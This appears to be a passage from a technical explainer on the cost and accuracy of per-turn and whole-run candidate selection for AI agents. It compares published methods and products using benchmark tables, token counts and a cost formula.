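| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 40.5 | 171,000 | 89,000 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 34.0 | 310,000 | 98,000 | 8.2 times |

With DeepSeek as the selector, the ratio ranged from 3.9 to 8.7. Selection roughly halved the number of turns, but this saved far less output than the extra candidates added. For K2-Horizon with four candidates, each additional solved task took about as much extra output as 54 ordinary runs.

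The ratios leave out input tokens. With eight candidates, K2-Horizon answered about 271 prompts per run instead of 70, and Kimi K3 read the history another 34 times. The ratios also count selector and generator tokens equally, although the two models may have very different prices.

The extra work also took time. Every run had an eight-hour limit, and the share of Qwen3.6's runs that hit it rose from 2.0 percent without selection to 4.4 percent with eight candidates. Bhandari and colleagues call their method more of a thought experiment than a practical approach because it needs so much computation.

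Kang and colleagues compared three forms of judging, with TMAX-9B as both generator and selector. With eight candidates per turn, the selector wrote about 600 tokens per run when judging listwise, 7,000 when judging pointwise and 125,700 when judging pairwise. Pairwise judging was the most accurate.

They also had the pairwise selector answer with a single token, "A" or "B", instead of writing out its reasons. Total output fell by 63 percent for the untrained selector and 45 percent for the distilled one, but total cost fell by only 21 and 24 percent, because most of the cost came from input tokens. Their prices come from a small model whose output tokens cost only 1.6 times as much as its input tokens. With the more usual ratio of about five, single-token answers would save more.

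The short verdicts raised TMAX-9B's success rate by one or two points with eight candidates, but lowered it with four. They also lowered the success rates of the 4B and 27B models, so the gain may be due to chance. Using more compute for judging didn't reliably help either. Scoring against several criteria more than doubled the selector's output and added only 0.3 points.

Per-turn selection can still use fewer tokens than making more complete runs. A single run with the distilled selector matched the 57.1 percent success rate of the best of five ordinary runs, using about a third of the tokens. This comparison excludes the one-off training of the selector.

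### Stopping when candidates agree

Most turns are routine, and sampling eight nearly identical calls wastes money. The software can instead sample two candidates and release the call if they match. If they differ, it samples six more and uses the judge. If the generator writes the correct call 90 percent of the time and its wrong calls never match, two candidates match 81 percent of the time. At the illustrative prices, the average cost falls from 7.95 to about 3.7 cents, or 1.6 times the cost of one answer. But if both candidates contain Friday, the software releases the wrong call without review.

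Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, used agreement to decide when to call a judge. Their method, CATTS, samples several actions at each turn, has a model group the equivalent ones, and counts the votes. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the two most popular actions, the margin is

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_2$$

The agent takes the most popular action unless $1-\Delta$ exceeds a threshold, in which case a judge chooses. Here $\Delta$ is the margin, the difference in vote share between the two most popular actions. With five candidates, a four-to-one vote gives a margin of 0.6 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.2. Instead of the margin, another version measures how widely the votes are spread.

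Lee and colleagues tested the method on two sets of website tasks, with gpt-oss-120b as both generator and judge. The last row shows the better version on each set.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per turn | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among five | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Judge at every turn | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
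| CATTS | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

CATTS used the judge on only 40 to 60 percent of turns, but it still used four to five times as much compute as sampling one action per turn, because it always sampled five candidates. Its main benefit was accuracy, though the results in the table overstate this because they use the best threshold for each set of tasks. Its score on WebArena-Lite averaged 45.6 percent across all the thresholds tried.

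The judge sometimes hurts results by overruling a clear majority. The success rate was 46.9 percent on tasks where it never did this and 35.0 percent on tasks where it did so at least once. Part of that difference may arise because long, difficult tasks give the judge more chances to overrule a majority, but the difference is consistent with the better results CATTS got by leaving clear majorities alone.

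### Sampling more only on doubtful turns

The software can save more by checking whether a turn is doubtful before it samples extra candidates. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this for coding agents. The model scores the generator's proposed action, and the agent carries it out unless the score falls below a threshold. In that case, the generator writes alternatives and the same model picks one.

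These are the results on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to an ordinary run:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of three whole runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Generator judges every turn | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B judges every turn | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
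| SWE-VERIFIER | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

SWE-VERIFIER sampled alternatives on fewer than 4 percent of turns. For MiniMax-M2.7, each additional solved problem cost about as much as five ordinary runs, by far the lowest such cost among these methods.

The real ratio is less favourable, because Zou and colleagues leave the small model out of the calculation even though it has to examine every proposed action. The gains are also uncertain. MiniMax-M2.7 gained 1.7 points, but the reported spread of its ordinary score is 1.4. One variant gained almost as much while sampling alternatives on only 0.45 percent of turns, or about once in five runs, so chance may explain part of the gains.

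Their cost formula shows why judging every turn rarely pays for itself through shorter runs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the input and output costs of an ordinary run, $u$ the share of turns with selection, and $z$ the share by which selection shortens the run. Let $\alpha$ be the price of cached input relative to new input, and $\beta$ the judge's output cost relative to the generator's. Apart from the cost of deciding which turns are doubtful, the run costs

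$$(1-z)\,\big\{X\,[1+\alpha u(n-1)] + Y\,[1+u(n-1)] + u\,(X+\beta Y)\big\}$$

With three candidates, $X = 4Y$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$, a run with selection at every turn would have to be 66 percent shorter to break even. With selection on 5 percent of turns, it would have to be only 9 percent shorter. The largest reduction in run length in the experiments was 19 percent.

A fixed rule for when to select may work nearly as well as a trained model. In a preliminary test, selecting only in the final phase of each run, or about 4 percent of turns, raised MiniMax-M2.7's score to 76.6 percent at 1.29 times the cost. Selecting at every fifth turn gave 75.0 percent at 1.39 times the cost. Each figure comes from a single pass through the benchmark, but selecting late makes sense because a mistake near the end leaves little time for repair.

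### Cheaper selection among whole runs

Judging whole runs can use more tokens than producing them. In DeepSWE tests by Han and colleagues, generating 16 runs took about 850,000 tokens, and the original workflow used even more to check them. Their method, LatentSift, which screens runs using the generator's internal states, also cut checking tokens by about half for two other coding agents without making the final choices worse.

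Han and colleagues also tried simply keeping the eight runs with the fewest steps, which did surprisingly well. For DeepSWE, the final score was 58.4 percent, compared with 60.1 percent with LatentSift. For another agent, R2EGym, the scores were 47.6 and 47.7 percent. A developer whose provider doesn't expose a model's internal states could try filtering by step count first.

Runs can also share work. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) made ten runs per problem, starting the first from scratch. Each later run had an even chance of starting from scratch or branching from a step in an earlier run. The software ignored earlier runs whose patches broke regression tests, and favoured branching from steps where the agent had read an unusual set of files and written many paragraphs of reasoning.

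The software restored the environment at that step by applying the saved code changes, which took seconds. If the agent had also changed something outside the repository, such as an installed package, the software reran the earlier commands.

| Benchmark and generator | Ten separate runs | Cost per problem | With branching | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 2.88 dollars | 75.6% | 2.38 dollars |
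| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 1.52 dollars | 60.2% | 1.32 dollars |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Devstral Small 2 | 28.7% | 1.29 dollars | 29.0% | 1.25 dollars |

The saving was 17.4 percent at best and only 3.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Larger savings are unlikely with this design. On average, only four or five of the ten runs are branches, and the early turns they skip are cheap because the context is still short.

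Ding and Zhang also tried using a language model to judge where to branch. On 50 problems, this raised the cost from $1.52 to $3.31 per problem and solved three fewer problems.

### Parallel attempts in products

Some coding products offer whole-run selection. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) describes an option in OpenAI's Codex Cloud that makes two to four independent attempts at one prompt and lets the user pick the best. Four attempts use roughly four times as many tokens as one.

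Version 2.2 of the coding tool Cursor added a judge that automatically recommends one solution when several agents work on the same problem, and explains why. According to Cursor, judging starts only after all the agents have finished, so the user waits for the slowest agent and then for the judge.

Bernstein, a smaller tool, goes further and merges the winner into the code automatically. It scores each attempt on its tests, code style, size and a judge's marks, and uses parallel attempts only for tasks tagged "complex" or "ambiguous". Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* argues that retries on an ambiguous task build on the same wrong assumption, and that parallel attempts take less time and fewer tokens. The argument about time is sound, but the one about tokens is doubtful, because a system that retries up to four times can stop at the first success, while four parallel attempts always use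 the tokens of four.

### Other ways to spend the money

**Retrying after an error** is the cheapest alternative. At the illustrative prices, a second attempt with a cached prompt costs about 0.45 cents. If 5 percent of calls return an error, retries add about 1 percent to the average bill. They don't help with the Friday date, because it produces no error, but they leave fewer failures for selection to fix.

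**Longer reasoning** is the closest alternative to selection. The 5.7 cents that selection adds would pay for 11,400 more output tokens from the generator, over 20 times the length of its usual answer. Selection is faster because the candidates are written in parallel. It's unclear which is more accurate for tool use, and Kang and colleagues say they didn't compare the two. CursorBench, a set of coding tasks from real Cursor sessions, scores models at several levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI publishes the results with the cost and number of tokens per task, so developers can see how extra reasoning affects both score and cost.

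Money is often better spent on a stronger model than on selection. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 alone scores about 88 percent, though in a different agent program, while K2-Horizon with Kimi K3 as selector scores 78 percent. Bhandari and colleagues found that Kimi K3, as selector, wrote nearly as many tokens per run as K2-Horizon wrote in a whole run without selection. Unless Kimi K3 needs far more tokens than that to do the task itself, using it only as a selector saves little.

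The same problem arises with short tool calls. Suppose a stronger model costs ten times as much per token as the calendar assistant's generator. One answer from the stronger model costs 22.5 cents. Eight candidates from the generator cost only 5.4 cents, but having the stronger model judge them costs another 25.5 cents, because it has to read both the whole conversation and the candidates. The total is about 31 cents, which is more than the stronger model's own answer would cost, and the judge can only choose from what the weaker model wrote.

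A strong selector with a weaker generator makes more sense when the prompt is short and the generator reasons at length. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each answer has 5,000, of which the judge reads only the final 500. Four cheap candidates and one strong judge call then cost about 16 cents, while one answer from the strong model costs 27 cents. The combination can also make sense when the generator has special training, such as fine-tuning on a company's own tools, and a stronger general model would use those tools less reliably.

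The developer can also use the larger model only on doubtful turns. On 202 of the SWE-bench problems, Zou and colleagues had their small model flag about 5 percent of turns and let MiniMax-M2.7 choose among the candidates on those turns. This solved 73.3 percent of the problems at 1.29 times the ordinary cost, compared with 72.0 percent at 1.24 times when the small model also made the choice. The difference in solve rate is well within the spread between runs, so a developer should first test using the small model for both steps, which is cheaper.
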